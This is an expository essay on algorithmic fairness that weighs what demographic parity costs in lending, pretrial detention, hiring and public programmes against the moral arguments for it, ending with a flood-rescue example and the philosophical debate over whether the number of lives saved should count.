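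Liu and colleagues ran the model on the same 2003 credit scores, with a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what a good loan earned, parity lowered the Black group's average score. When a default cost ten times what a good loan earned, parity did not lower it, because the bank was so strict with everyone that even the shared approval rate was low. Equal opportunity did not lower the group's average score at either ratio.

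The 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions, and a milder penalty for default would make harm less likely. The model covers one round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no effect on the applicant. A credit score is also a narrow measure of how someone's life is going. It wouldn't show whether a loan that ended in default had paid for a car that got the borrower to work or had led to an eviction.

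Still, the model gives a reason for partial enforcement that is unrelated to the bank's profit. If the bank is stricter than is best for borrowers, the first steps towards parity raise the disadvantaged group's average score, even where full parity would lower it. Liu and colleagues suggest dropping the comparison between groups. The bank would decide how much profit to give up, then choose the approval rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most within that limit. This requires a good forecast of how loans will affect borrowers, which lenders may not have.

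### Pretrial detention

In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much parity reduces public safety, using records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, so differences in crime did not come from jailing more or fewer people. The rule that prevented the most crime detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. The table compares this rule with three fairer ones.

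| Rule | Extra violent crime by released defendants | Detainees who are low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 9% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

A "low-risk" detainee is someone the safety-maximising rule would have released. Seventeen per cent of detainees is about 5% of all defendants, which would be roughly 170 of the 3,377. Parity raises the white detention rate from 18% to 30% and lowers the Black rate from 40% to 30%, so the additional detainees are white and the people released in their place are Black. A court could avoid detaining those additional white defendants by lowering the Black rate to 18% instead, but violent crime would then rise by more than 9%.

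These figures count arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, white offenders escape arrest more often and look safer than they are. The true increase in crime under parity would then be less than 9%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this bias matters less for violent crime than for minor offences, because the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches what victims and offenders report.

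The study also counts violence over two years, but pretrial detention usually ends much sooner, so detaining a defendant would prevent only some of the crimes that the study counts as prevented. Its records leave out people who spent much of those two years in custody without a violent arrest, so it is unknown how they would have behaved if released.

### Hiring

Employers have less freedom than the lenders in these models, because the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars them from using different test cut-offs for different races or sexes. Personnel psychologists have therefore tried to increase parity by changing how much each test counts towards an applicant's total score. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett published a method in 2007 that finds, for each level of expected job performance, the test weights that bring the groups' hiring rates closest together. The results form a Pareto frontier,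 produced by varying test weights instead of cut-offs.

In this invented example of the frontier, an employer uses a reasoning test and a structured interview. Within each group, the test has a correlation of 0.5 with job performance and the interview 0.4, and the two are uncorrelated with each other. Group a averages one standard deviation higher than group b on the test and 0.2 higher in the interview. The employer sets one cut-off on the total score so that it hires 20% of group a. People hired from a group perform better than people picked from it at random, and the middle column of the table gives the loss in that advantage.

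| Weight of test to interview | Performance gain lost | Hired from group b |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 (best prediction) | none | 4% |
| 1 to 2 | 9% | 7% |
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 10% |
| Interview only | 38% | 15% |

Even an employer that drops its best test hires group b at only three quarters of group a's rate, which fails the four-fifths rule. Changing the weights to reach parity sacrifices a lot of job performance because it makes the employer worse at ranking people within each group. Separate cut-offs don't change that ranking, but they would still sacrifice some performance, since the last people hired from group b would have lower scores than some of those refused in group a.

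Real employers often start from a worse position than this one because nobody chose their weights carefully, so they can gain more. Song, Wee and Newman (2017) report in *Diversity Shrinkage* that in earlier studies, weights from the frontier sometimes more than doubled the number of job offers to minority applicants compared with weighting every test equally. In their own simulations, part of the gain disappeared when an employer applied the weights to new applicants. The loss was sizeable when the employer mixed cognitive tests with other kinds, such as personality tests, and had calculated the weights from 500 people or fewer.

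### Projects where equality cost almost nothing

Some researchers doubt that the conflict matters much in practice. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined four tasks in which an organisation can help only a limited number of people or places:

- A county in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going back to jail.
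- Housing inspectors in San José, California, had to choose which of 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties to visit first.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- A crowdfunding site for teachers, which the researchers studied through public data and not as partners, might help 1,000 projects at risk of missing their funding goal.

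In every task, an ordinary model reached a larger share of those in need in one group than in another. In Kansas, the model found a 50% higher share of those who would return to jail among white people than among others. The researchers then used past data to set a separate cut-off for each group, so that the model would reach the same share of those in need in each, and tested the cut-offs on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, and the share of selected cases that truly needed help changed by less than one percentage point in all four tasks.

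This is good evidence about equal opportunity, the criterion Rodolfa and colleagues enforced, but not about parity. In the credit data, parity cost four times as much as equal opportunity. Equal opportunity also lets a programme select a larger share of a group that has a greater need for help, which parity does not allow.

The researchers offer two explanations for why parity did so little harm. First, places were scarce, so many people just below the cutoff needed help about as much as those just above it, and swapping them made little difference. In El Salvador, the ministry could reach about 3% of students, compared with the 30% of defendants detained in the Broward study. Second, the models may have predicted about equally well for each group. But when the researchers varied the number of places in the Kansas project, parity did almost no harm at any number they tried, which counts somewhat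 against scarcity as the main reason.

A difference of one percentage point can matter a lot. If a lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 82% and its borrowers repay 90% of the time, all its profit comes from the 8 points in between, so a one-point drop in the repayment rate cuts its profit by an eighth.

### When the records are biased

All these studies use recorded outcomes to measure the losses from parity. If the records are wrong about one group, parity can appear to reduce profit when it actually increases it.

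A variation on the lending example shows this. In the original, repayment probabilities run from 0 to 1 in group a and from 0 to 0.8 in group b. Suppose instead that the groups are equally likely to repay, with probabilities from 0 to 1 in both, but the lender's records wrongly list one in five of group b's repaid loans as defaults. A borrower in group b with a true probability of 0.9 then appears to have one of 0.72. The records look the same as before, with group b's probabilities running from 0 to 0.8, so the lender makes the same decisions.

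| Rule | Approved (a, b) | Change in profit according to the records | True change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off at 0.5 | 50.0%, 37.5% | none | none |
| Full parity, both cut-offs moved | 44.4%, 44.4% | −1.9% | +2.0% |
| Full parity, only group b's cut-off lowered | 50.0%, 50.0% | −3.4% | +3.2% |

The single cut-off rejects people in group b whose true probability of repaying is between 0.5 and 0.625, all of whom are worth lending to. Under parity, some or all of them get loans. The rule in the last row is the most profitable, even though it looks the most wasteful in the records.

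Parity can raise profit even if bias explains only part of the gap. If group b's true probabilities ran from 0 to 0.9, so that half the recorded shortfall was real, the parity rule in the middle row would still raise profit by 0.3%.

Blum and Stangl (2019) proved more generally, in *Recovering from Biased Data*, that for several kinds of bias in the training data, a model trained under an equal opportunity constraint is the most accurate one possible on the true outcomes. Liu and colleagues reach the related conclusion that parity leaves a disadvantaged group of borrowers better off in more situations when the bank underestimates the group's scores and so lends to it too little.

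Both versions of the story produce the same records, so the lender needs other evidence to tell which is true. It could, for example, audit a sample of supposed defaults, just as Corbett-Davies and colleagues checked arrest data against victims' reports. Without such evidence, possible bias is a reason to distrust a cost estimate, but it does not show that the true cost is zero.

### Does the framing assume its conclusion?

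In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) object that researchers who model fairness and accuracy as a trade-off rule out from the start that the two might support each other.

Part of their argument is that accuracy in these studies usually means agreement with recorded outcomes, and those records may reflect past injustices. Their example is redlining, in which US lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants. A model trained on those decisions learns to classify good borrowers as likely defaulters, and doing so raises its measured accuracy. They also object that the phrase "cost of fairness" puts the burden of proof on fairness, when one could equally speak of the "cost of accuracy".

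They are right about the labels, as the retold lending example shows. Their claim that the framing itself creates the conflict is weaker. Whatever a lender is maximising, adding a constraint cannot improve the best result it can reach, but may leave that result unchanged, so the cost can be zero. Rodolfa and colleagues used this framing to measure a trade-off and found almost none. Nor does the conflict always depend on labels. A bank that loses $700 on a default has lost the money, however accuracy is defined. The mistake is to treat the recorded cost as the true cost, which researchers can do or avoid within the same framing.

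Cooper and Abrams have a point about the burden of proof. Starting from the most profitable or safest rule is a convention, and it makes every step towards parity look like a loss from a natural state. They mention Corbett-Davies and colleagues as a rare exception, because that paper also reports how much parity is lost by choosing the safest rule. In Broward County, that rule produced a gap of 22 percentage points between Black and white detention rates. A decision maker should see both this gap and the loss in safety from reducing it, because they describe the same choice.

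### What decides the size of the cost

Parity costs 1.9% in the worked example and 30% in the credit data, and much of the difference can come from the lender's break-even point. The table uses the original 10,000 applicants, with accurate records, and changes only how much a default costs compared with what a good loan earns.

| Break-even chance of repayment | Parity gap before enforcement | Profit lost under full parity |
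|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 points | 1.9% |
| 60% | 15.0 points | 4.8% |
| 70% | 17.5 points | 13% |
| 80% | 20.0 points | 44% |

If the gain on a good loan and the loss on a default always add up to the same amount, the money lost to parity grows about two and a half times from the top row to the bottom, while the lender's initial profit shrinks to a ninth. The smaller initial profit accounts for most of the rise in the percentage lost. Parity therefore takes a large share of profit where margins are thin. Hardt and colleagues assumed a break-even point of 82%, close to the bottom row.

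The loss from full parity also grows with the square of the original gap. The decision maker loses less when the disadvantaged group is small, but in Liu and colleagues' model a small group is also the most exposed to over-lending.

Even perfect prediction does not eliminate the cost of parity. Hardt and colleagues note that equal opportunity, by contrast, becomes cheaper as a lender's predictions improve, and with perfect predictions it costs nothing. Suppose the earlier lender, with the $300 gain and the $700 loss, serves two groups of equal size, in which 80% and 50% would repay. With perfect foresight, it earns $195 per applicant. Its cheapest way to reach parity is to turn away 30% of group a, all of whom it knows would repay. This costs $45 per applicant, or 23% of its profit. The square law no longer applies because nobody is near the cut-off, so closing half the gap costs half as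 much.

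## When is there a moral reason to enforce parity?

Giving up profit or safety for equal selection rates makes sense only if equal rates have value. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about when they do, and their reasons affect how much of the gap in rates a decision maker should close.

### Do the groups differ, or only their records?

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace much of the disagreement to assumptions people rarely state. A university might want to admit applicants for their perseverance or intelligence, but it can observe only stand-ins such as exam scores and questionnaires. It may assume that the stand-ins reflect the real qualities equally well in every group, which Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". Or it may assume "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have the same spread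 of real qualities and any difference in scores comes from how the university measures them. To support this second assumption, they cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, a US admissions test, worked differently for African American students.

Under the first assumption, the university should treat applicants with similar scores alike, even if that produces unequal admission rates. Under the second, it should enforce parity, because the groups are equally able and admitting them at different rates would create a difference that did not exist before. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) similarly recommends parity in practice where biased measurement has made the recorded outcome untrustworthy.

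Biased measurement justifies full parity only if the groups are really equal. Suppose 60% of group a and 50% of group b could complete a degree, but their scores suggest 60% and 30%. The scores are unfair to group b, but equal admission rates would overcorrect. Friedler and colleagues count this as discrimination against group a, some of whose members would lose places to less able applicants.

Friedler and colleagues also allow "we're all equal" a looser meaning. On this reading, the groups may differ in ability today, but only because of circumstances such as bad local schools, so the university should treat them as if they were equal. The paper groups both meanings together because the mathematics is the same, but the moral situations are quite different. If the groups are already equal in ability, parity corrects the university's error about its applicants, but if they do differ today,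 the university is right about them and parity means admitting some people who are less well prepared.

### Potential, ability and measurement

Hertweck and colleagues separate the two situations by following a person through four stages: innate potential, realised abilities, measured features and the final decision. Measurement bias occurs when the measured features misrepresent a person's abilities. "Life's bias" is their term for anything that makes people of equal potential end up with unequal abilities, such as differences in schooling or parental wealth.

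In an example from the researcher Reuben Binns, women have worse loan repayment records than men. Perhaps clerks let men pay late but hold women to the deadline, which is measurement bias. Or perhaps women are more often single parents and really do find it harder to repay, which is life's bias. In both cases a woman may lose a loan because of something she is not responsible for. If that is why measurement bias is unfair, life's bias seems unfair for the same reason.

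But some of life's bias may be just, since people's abilities also reflect their own choices. Hertweck and colleagues therefore arrive at the candidate rule that we should enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and differ because of either measurement bias or unjust life's bias.

Applying the rule requires a theory of justice. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust unless people are responsible for them. Followers of the philosopher John Rawls accept inequalities that reflect different talents and motivations, provided that social class at birth did not shape them and that society's institutions do as much as possible for the worst off. Suppose two groups have equal talent for selling, but families in one group admire salespeople and their children grow up keen to go into sales. A luck egalitarian would probably call the resulting difference in skill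 unjust, because nobody chooses the attitudes they grow up with. A Rawlsian could accept it if those two conditions hold. They would then disagree about parity in hiring even if they had no dispute about the facts.

The theories differ less in practice because, as Hertweck and colleagues point out, both imply that the present-day United States is very unjust. They also doubt that free choice alone could make groups of equal potential differ on average. If one group makes a certain choice far more often, something outside its members' control presumably caused the difference.

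The requirement of equal potential is the weakest part of the rule. No one can measure innate potential, and luck egalitarians have little reason to accept the requirement, because people do not choose their native talents. On their view, a group born with less talent for some job would have as good a claim to correction as one held back by bad schools.

### A disorder caused by injustice

Hertweck and colleagues reject their own rule on other grounds. They imagine a painful congenital disorder that greatly shortens life. Every fetus starts with the same risk, but pollution raises it. Discrimination has left many mothers in the green group too poor to move away from chemical factories, so the disorder is more common among green children than orange ones. A therapy during pregnancy cures it but leaves the child with migraines about once a month. Doctors can predict perfectly which fetuses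 have the disorder, and they treat only those.

The groups are equal in potential and an injustice has made them differ, so the rule requires equal treatment rates. But any departure from the perfect predictions harms someone and helps no one. Suppose each group has 1,000 pregnancies, with 20 cases of the disorder in the green group and 10 in the orange. Treating 15 in each group would leave five green children with the disorder and give five healthy orange children migraines. Treating 20 in each would spare the green children the disorder but give ten healthy orange children migraines.

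This argument is stronger than the usual argument against parity, that it lowers total welfare. Critics of utilitarianism object that it makes some people worse off to benefit others, but that objection doesn't apply here, because each child gets the decision that is best for that child. So no one has even a weak complaint about the unequal rates. The green families have a serious complaint about the pollution, but equal treatment rates would not address it.

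The example refutes the rule as a universal claim. It is less relevant to jobs and university places, which are scarce and which most rejected applicants wanted. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many other benefits also harm some recipients, such as students admitted to a university that is too demanding for them. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, keep the argument from unjust life's bias but restrict it to decisions where selection benefits everyone, whatever their abilities. This restriction seems right. Job interviews for qualified applicants meet that condition, but loans do not, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off.

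Where the condition fails, parity can harm both groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a treatment that makes patients 0.4 units better off if they escape its side effects and 0.4 units worse off otherwise. On average, it helps only patients who are more likely than not to escape the side effects, and minority patients are less likely to escape them than others. Parity means treating more minority patients, possibly including some whom the treatment will probably harm, and fewer majority patients, possibly leaving out some it would have helped. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making people worse off and no one better off.

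What counts as a benefit can also depend on what people want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) discusses software that recommends whether doctors should try to resuscitate a patient. Requiring equal recommendation rates across races could override real differences in patients' preferences. Some of those differences may come from mistrust of medicine, which past injustice may have caused, but ignoring patients' wishes is a poor way to repair that mistrust.

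### What can justify an unequal outcome?

These cases suggest asking what could justify giving people unequal benefits, instead of asking what made the groups differ. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, build a general definition of group fairness around that idea. Let U be the benefit or harm that a decision brings to a decision subject. Let J be the feature that gives some people a stronger claim to the benefit than others, such as need or merit. An egalitarian then requires, for every value j,

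E(U | J=j, A=a) = E(U | J=j, A=b).

People with equal claims must be able to expect the same benefit on average, whichever group they belong to. This principle is also known as fair equality of chances.

The principle applies to procedures and allows for mistakes. A lender who refuses someone who would have repaid has treated that person unjustly, but the lender's procedure can still be fair if such mistakes happen equally often to good borrowers in both groups.

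Demographic parity, separation and sufficiency all follow from the formula, depending on what one puts in for U and J.

| What the benefit is | What justifies unequal benefits | What fairness requires |
|---|---|---|
| Being selected | Nothing | Demographic parity |
| Being selected | The true outcome, such as whether the person would repay | Separation |
| The outcome itself | The decision | Sufficiency |

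The last row fits only unusual cases, such as a doctor who clears people for a dangerous sport. Here the benefit is surviving, and someone who takes part against the doctor's advice arguably has a weaker complaint if they are hurt.

Parity is the right criterion when everyone has an equal claim. Jury duty is roughly like this, since few adults have a better claim than others to avoid it. The second counterexample by Hertweck and colleagues is another such case. It describes a flood in which everyone equally deserves rescue, and it involves no past injustice.

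Parity also follows when claims differ between individuals but not between groups. Suppose half of each group is qualified for a job, and an employer hires 60% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the others, regardless of group. It then hires 40% of each group. This reasoning covers both halves of the candidate rule. If true ability justifies unequal outcomes and the groups differ only in their records, fairness requires parity. It also requires parity if innate potential justifies unequal outcomes and the groups have the same potential, even if their current abilities differ.

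The reverse does not hold, because careless selection in one group can satisfy parity while giving its qualified members a worse chance than the other group's. In the disorder example, the benefit is health, and having the disorder justifies treatment. The doctors satisfy the formula exactly, even though they treat the two groups at different rates.

The formula does not determine what J should be. A bank will say that only the ability to repay justifies a loan, which leads to separation. A luck egalitarian will say that only free choices can justify unequal outcomes, which will often lead to parity. People who argue about fairness criteria are often disagreeing about J, and it helps to make that explicit.

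### Reasons that do not depend on applicants' claims

A decision maker may also want parity because of a debt from the past or because of what equal selection would bring about.

The most familiar moral reason to enforce parity is to compensate for historical injustice. Weerts and colleagues give the example of job interviews, where places are limited, so turning away an applicant from an advantaged group makes room for someone else. They suggest that members of that group might be willing to give up places as compensation. Their argument is about equal error rates, but it also applies to parity. It does not apply to their example of medical treatment, because treating one group less accurately does not help the other.

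Enforcing parity is an imprecise way to compensate for injustice. In the worked lending example, full parity takes loans from the weakest successful applicants in group a, who may have gained least from their group's advantages. It gives loans to the strongest of those refused in group b, who are not necessarily the people injustice hurt most. The lender could protect the group a applicants by leaving their cut-off unchanged and bearing the cost itself, but it could identify the people in group b whom injustice hurt most only by looking at individual histories.

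Integration is a forward-looking reason to enforce parity. Friedler and colleagues describe a university that wants to be a "social equalizer" and so admits applicants from different class backgrounds at about the same rate. They fit this into "we're all equal" by imagining applicants with the same class background. That seems forced, because a university might want a mixed student body, or a profession open to every class, without believing anything about applicants' hidden abilities. But equal selection rates are only loosely connected to integration. If five times as many men as women apply, parity leaves the university with five times as many male students as female students. A university that cares about integration should probably worry more about who applies than about selection rates.

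Enforcing parity may also break a feedback loop. The lender described earlier knows so little about group b that it predicts a 60% chance of repayment for everyone in it and approves nobody. Because it never lends to them, it never learns more. But half of group b might in fact repay 90% of the time and the other half 30%, just as in group a. If the lender approves 1,000 people in group b, it loses about $100,000. If it learns from their records to tell the two halves apart, it can approve 500 of the group's next 1,000 applicants, earn about $200 on each and recover the loss. Approval rates are then 50% in both groups, without any further enforcement.

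Careless selection can start the opposite loop by giving a group a bad track record. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes a deliberate version, in which an organisation selects unqualified members of a group so that their failure will "justify" discriminating against the group later. The lender in the example learns something useful only because it wants to find good borrowers.

### The case against parity

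*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) lists two standard objections to parity, that it reduces efficiency and that it is not meritocratic. The objection about merit would remain even if parity did not reduce efficiency.

Under full parity in the lending example, the lender refuses someone in group a with a 55% chance of repaying and approves someone in group b with a 45% chance. Weerts and colleagues explain that many people find this wrong because it appears to violate formal equality of opportunity, the principle that decision makers should judge applicants only on relevant attributes, and because it holds the two groups to different standards.

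They also show where the objection fails. Suppose that managers' prejudice lowers the appraisal score of everyone in one group by five points. An employer that requires a score of 70 from all applicants then requires members of that group to perform at a level that deserves 75. The single cut-off is therefore a double standard, and a cut-off of 65 for that group removes it. The objection still applies fully to parity enforced for compensation or integration, because in those cases the lower-scoring applicant really is less likely to succeed. Someone who defends parity on those grounds has to argue that the aim is important enough to justify treating individuals differently by group.

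Another objection is that a decision maker can satisfy the metric without achieving the good it stands for. Weerts and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They imagine a disease that is equally common in two groups but often causes no symptoms in one of them, so doctors miss more cases in that group. This looks like the ideal case for parity, because the groups are truly equal and the measurement is biased.

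Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 people in each group have the disease, and that doctors detect all the cases in group a but only half of those in group b. Parity then requires them to treat 50 more people per 1,000 in group b. Only 50 of the 950 untreated people are ill, and the doctors can't tell which, so two or three of the 50 extra patients would benefit and the rest would suffer severe side effects. The employer can undo the bias in the appraisal scores because it affects everyone in the group about equally, but no choice of cut-off can show the doctors which of the untreated people are ill.

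*Fairness Through Awareness* adds that parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. An organisation can also satisfy parity but still choose the wrong people out of ignorance, for instance by looking for economics students in a group whose most talented members study something else.

Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examines the arguments in that paper and those of Hardt and colleagues, and finds the case against parity "rather weak". That seems right for the arguments about careless or malicious selection. They show that a decision maker can satisfy parity and still be unfair, which is also true of most other statistical criteria, but not that an employer who selects carefully within each group has no reason to care about the gap between the groups. The disorder example is a stronger objection to parity, because there even the best way of enforcing it is wrong.

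### How much parity each reason supports

If the reason for parity is measurement bias, the size of the bias determines how much parity to enforce. In the earlier lending example, the lender's records understate group b's chances of repaying. In the version where half the recorded shortfall is real, the group's true probabilities run up to 0.9 instead of the recorded 0.8. A recorded probability of 0.444 in group b then corresponds to a true one of 0.5, where the lender breaks even.

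| Rule | Parity gap in points | True change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off at 0.5 | 12.5 | none |
| Group b's cut-off lowered to 0.444 | 5.6 | +1.0% |
| Full parity, both cut-offs moved | 0 | +0.3% |

The middle rule holds everyone to the same true standard and also earns the most, so enforcing parity up to that point involves no trade-off. Measurement bias is not a reason to go further, and full parity would need a different argument.

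In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) turn this idea into a general test. Let α be the fraction of the recorded difference in base rates that is real. The parity gap may be at most α times the recorded difference, so the test requires full parity when α is zero and allows a gap as large as the recorded difference when α is one. If the recorded base rates are 80% and 50% and a third of the difference is real, approval rates may differ by up to 10 points.

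They also find that setting α too high may lead the decision maker to exaggerate the true difference between the groups, while setting it too low guarantees some wrong decisions. In the example, with full parity, at most 95% of decisions, averaged over the two groups, could match the truth.

The test is only a rough guide for a lender who cannot predict perfectly. In the original lending example, where the records are accurate, the base rates are 50% and 40%, but the most profitable cut-off produces a gap of 12.5 points. The lender fails the test even when α is one, although it applied the same accurate standard to every applicant. Choosing α is also hard, because nobody can observe the true difference. Yeom and Tschantz would leave the choice to social research and public dialogue.

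The feedback loop justifies enforcement only until the lender has approved enough people in group b to learn who repays. That may take far fewer approvals than parity would require.

The proportional correction used for measurement bias might also be applied to unjust life's bias. Weerts and colleagues consider lowering an employer's cut-off by as much as unequal schooling has lowered a group's scores, but warn that a luck egalitarian would first have to work out how much of the difference comes from luck and how much from choice. The scores are also accurate in this case, so the correction has a real cost, and the employer who would bear it may have had nothing to do with the schools. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer's view that people disagree about when in life the playing field should be levelled. Someone could reasonably want a university to correct for most of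 the effects of bad schooling but a hospital hiring surgeons to correct for very little, since a university still has years to teach its students what they missed.

Compensation and integration are reasons to give parity some weight, but they don't determine how much parity to enforce, and other considerations can outweigh them. A bank that helped cause a group's poverty might owe that group more than 1.9% of a year's profit. But if parity would cost the bank 30%, as in the credit data, it might do more good by spending the same money on debt relief for the people it harmed. A hospital that neglected a community for decades can make amends by opening clinics there, which is much better redress than withholding a treatment from another patient who will die without it.

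## Is it right to save fewer lives so that groups have more equal chances?

Parity may matter even where nobody has wronged anyone. Hertweck and colleagues argue this using the example of a flood. Drones are rescuing people from drowning in a city and its suburbs, and a model determines where each drone goes. Its designers first set it only to save as many lives as possible. People live closer together in the city, so a drone is much more likely to save someone there. The model therefore sends drones to the suburbs only after they have rescued a large share of the people in the city. Most city residents belong to the orange group and most suburban residents to the green group, so an orange person is perhaps ten times as likely to be rescued as a green one.

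Hertweck and colleagues think parity is morally required here because everyone needs rescue equally and nobody should have a worse chance of survival for living somewhere thinly populated. Differences in merit, need or responsibility could justify unequal chances, but the orange group has no stronger claim on any of these grounds. The groups live apart only because people have a slight inborn preference for neighbours like themselves, which can separate two groups over time, so past injustice plays no part.

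They accept that saving more lives also matters morally, and conclude that the right rule is "something in between" saving the most people and full parity, but they do not say where in between. They admit that this example is less robust than their disorder example, in which enforcing parity only did harm.

### What equal chances cost in lives

Suppose 1,000 people are stranded in each area. Everyone in the city is orange, everyone in the suburbs is green, and there is time for 100 flights. Each flight to the city saves five people, and each flight to the suburbs saves one. The table rounds flights and people to whole numbers.

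| Rule | Flights (city, suburbs) | Total saved | Chance of rescue (city, suburbs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | 100, 0 | 500 | 50%, 0% |
| City chance ten times as high | 67, 33 | 367 | 33%, 3.3% |
| Even split of flights | 50, 50 | 300 | 25%, 5% |
| Equal chances | 17, 83 | 167 | 8.3%, 8.3% |

Moving one flight from the city, where it would have saved five people, to the suburbs means four fewer lives saved overall and narrows the gap by 0.6 percentage points. This is the same for every flight moved, so each point means 6.7 fewer lives saved, and closing half the gap loses half as many lives as closing all of it. The lender in the earlier example, by contrast, could close half its gap for a quarter of the full cost, because it began with applicants it was nearly indifferent about.

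Parity sacrifices far fewer lives if the suburbs are small. With only 100 people stranded there, 33 flights give everyone in both areas a 33% chance of being saved, and the drones save 367 people. Full parity then means 133 fewer lives saved, instead of 333 fewer.

### Should the numbers count?

Utilitarians would send every flight to the city. As Parfit (1997) explains, most people think the size of the benefits is one relevant fact when choosing between policies, but utilitarians think it is all that matters. They count a suburban life and a city life equally, so they hold that saving five people outweighs saving one.

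In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) denies that five lives outweigh one. He imagines having a drug that six people need to survive. One of them needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give each a 50% chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

One of Taurek's arguments starts from the claim that David would do nothing wrong by keeping the drug if it belonged to him. Taurek infers that if he owned the drug himself and David were his friend, he could give it to David. He concludes that there cannot be a general duty to save the five, since merely liking someone would hardly cancel a duty that serious.

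Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions the step from what David may do for himself to what an outsider may do for him. He considers a choice between saving one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Taurek thinks that if the second stranger may save his own arm, an outsider may save it for him. Parfit asks whether the outsider could have a duty that the second stranger lacks. An obvious difference between them is that the arm is the second stranger's own. People may give extra weight to their own lives and limbs, and perhaps to their friends', but a rescue service choosing between strangers has no such reason to favor one of them.

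Taurek also argues that losses to different people do not add up. If someone told David that five deaths are worse than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" None of the five would lose more than one life. In the same way, many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine.

He is right that no one suffers a fivefold loss, but it does not follow that the fifth death gives a rescuer no further reason to act, since the fifth person stands to lose as much as David does. *Why the numbers should sometimes count* (1988) defends the more moderate position that numbers always matter and may sometimes decide whom to save.

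Taurek also discusses a case much like the flood, in which a volcano erupts on an island with many people at the north end and a handful in the south, and there is only one Coast Guard ship. He accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north, but not because more deaths are worse. His reason is that the ship is a public resource on which everyone has an equal claim, and people who did not know where they would be in an emergency could all agree in advance to save the greater number, because that gives each of them the best chance. In the flood, too, someone equally likely to be in either area has a better chance of rescue if every drone goes to the city (25%) than under equal chances (8.3%).

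The argument weakens when people know where they live. If most islanders live permanently in the north, southerners have little reason to agree to a ship that will always go north first. Taurek expects them to hold out for a fairer policy, a smaller contribution or some other compensation. The green group is in the same position as the southerners. The best explanation of why it matters that the people left behind all belong to one group is probably that the rule did not improve their own chances too.

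But northerners could also complain. Equal chances would cut a city resident's chance from 50% to 8.3%. If both sides bargain only for themselves, the result will depend on their bargaining power. If they have to choose as though they did not know where they lived, the argument for saving the greater number applies again.

### Claims and lotteries

The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness and the number of people saved both matter. In his 1990 article "Fairness", he argues that people's claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) explains that a claim is a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to them as a matter of fairness. Need, merit and desert can all support a claim. A claim is weaker than a right, which settles what must happen, but it still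 counts when someone else's claim is stronger.

If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it directly to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives the loser a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". If one patient's claim is slightly stronger, he thinks it implausible that the other should have no chance. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery, in which patients with stronger claims have better chances.

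Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions. People with stronger claims must have a higher chance of selection, and everyone with a claim must have some chance. The simplest lottery that meets both conditions picks winners one at a time and gives each remaining person a chance equal to their claim divided by the total of all remaining claims. If three people have claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to one place, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. Always choosing the top scorer breaks both conditions, because everyone else has no chance, however strong their claim. A lottery that gives everyone an equal chance breaks the first condition, because a stronger claim doesn't raise a person's chance.

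Everyone in the flood has equal need and an equal claim to rescue. People who live close together can be rescued with fewer flights, but the rescuers do not owe them more. Fairness in Broome's sense therefore requires equal chances of survival. A coin toss that sends the whole fleet to one area or the other would give city residents a 25% chance and suburban residents 5%, because 100 flights can rescue half the city but only a tenth of the suburbs. Equal chances require a lottery in which the suburbs win five times out of six.

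That lottery saves 167 people on average, the same number as dividing the flights 17 to 83. But it leaves one area with no survivors, so the actual rescue rates differ by either 50 points in the city's favour or 10 points in the suburbs' favour. Both methods give people equal chances, but only dividing the flights gives the two areas equal selection rates.

A lottery can also be weighted by the number of people each flight could save. For each flight, every person it could save might get one ticket, so that the city has five tickets and the suburbs one. This saves 433 people on average and gives everyone some chance. City residents still have a 42% chance of being saved and suburban residents 1.7%, a ratio of 25 to 1, because the city gets five times as many flights and each saves five times as many people.

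In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome concludes that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one. He would still save the five without tossing it, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. A drone sent to the city also saves five people, and a drone sent to the suburbs saves one, so someone who agrees with Broome about the single choice has some reason to send each drone to the city. But making that choice 100 times leaves everyone in the suburbs with no chance of being saved, which may be more unfair than any one of those choices.

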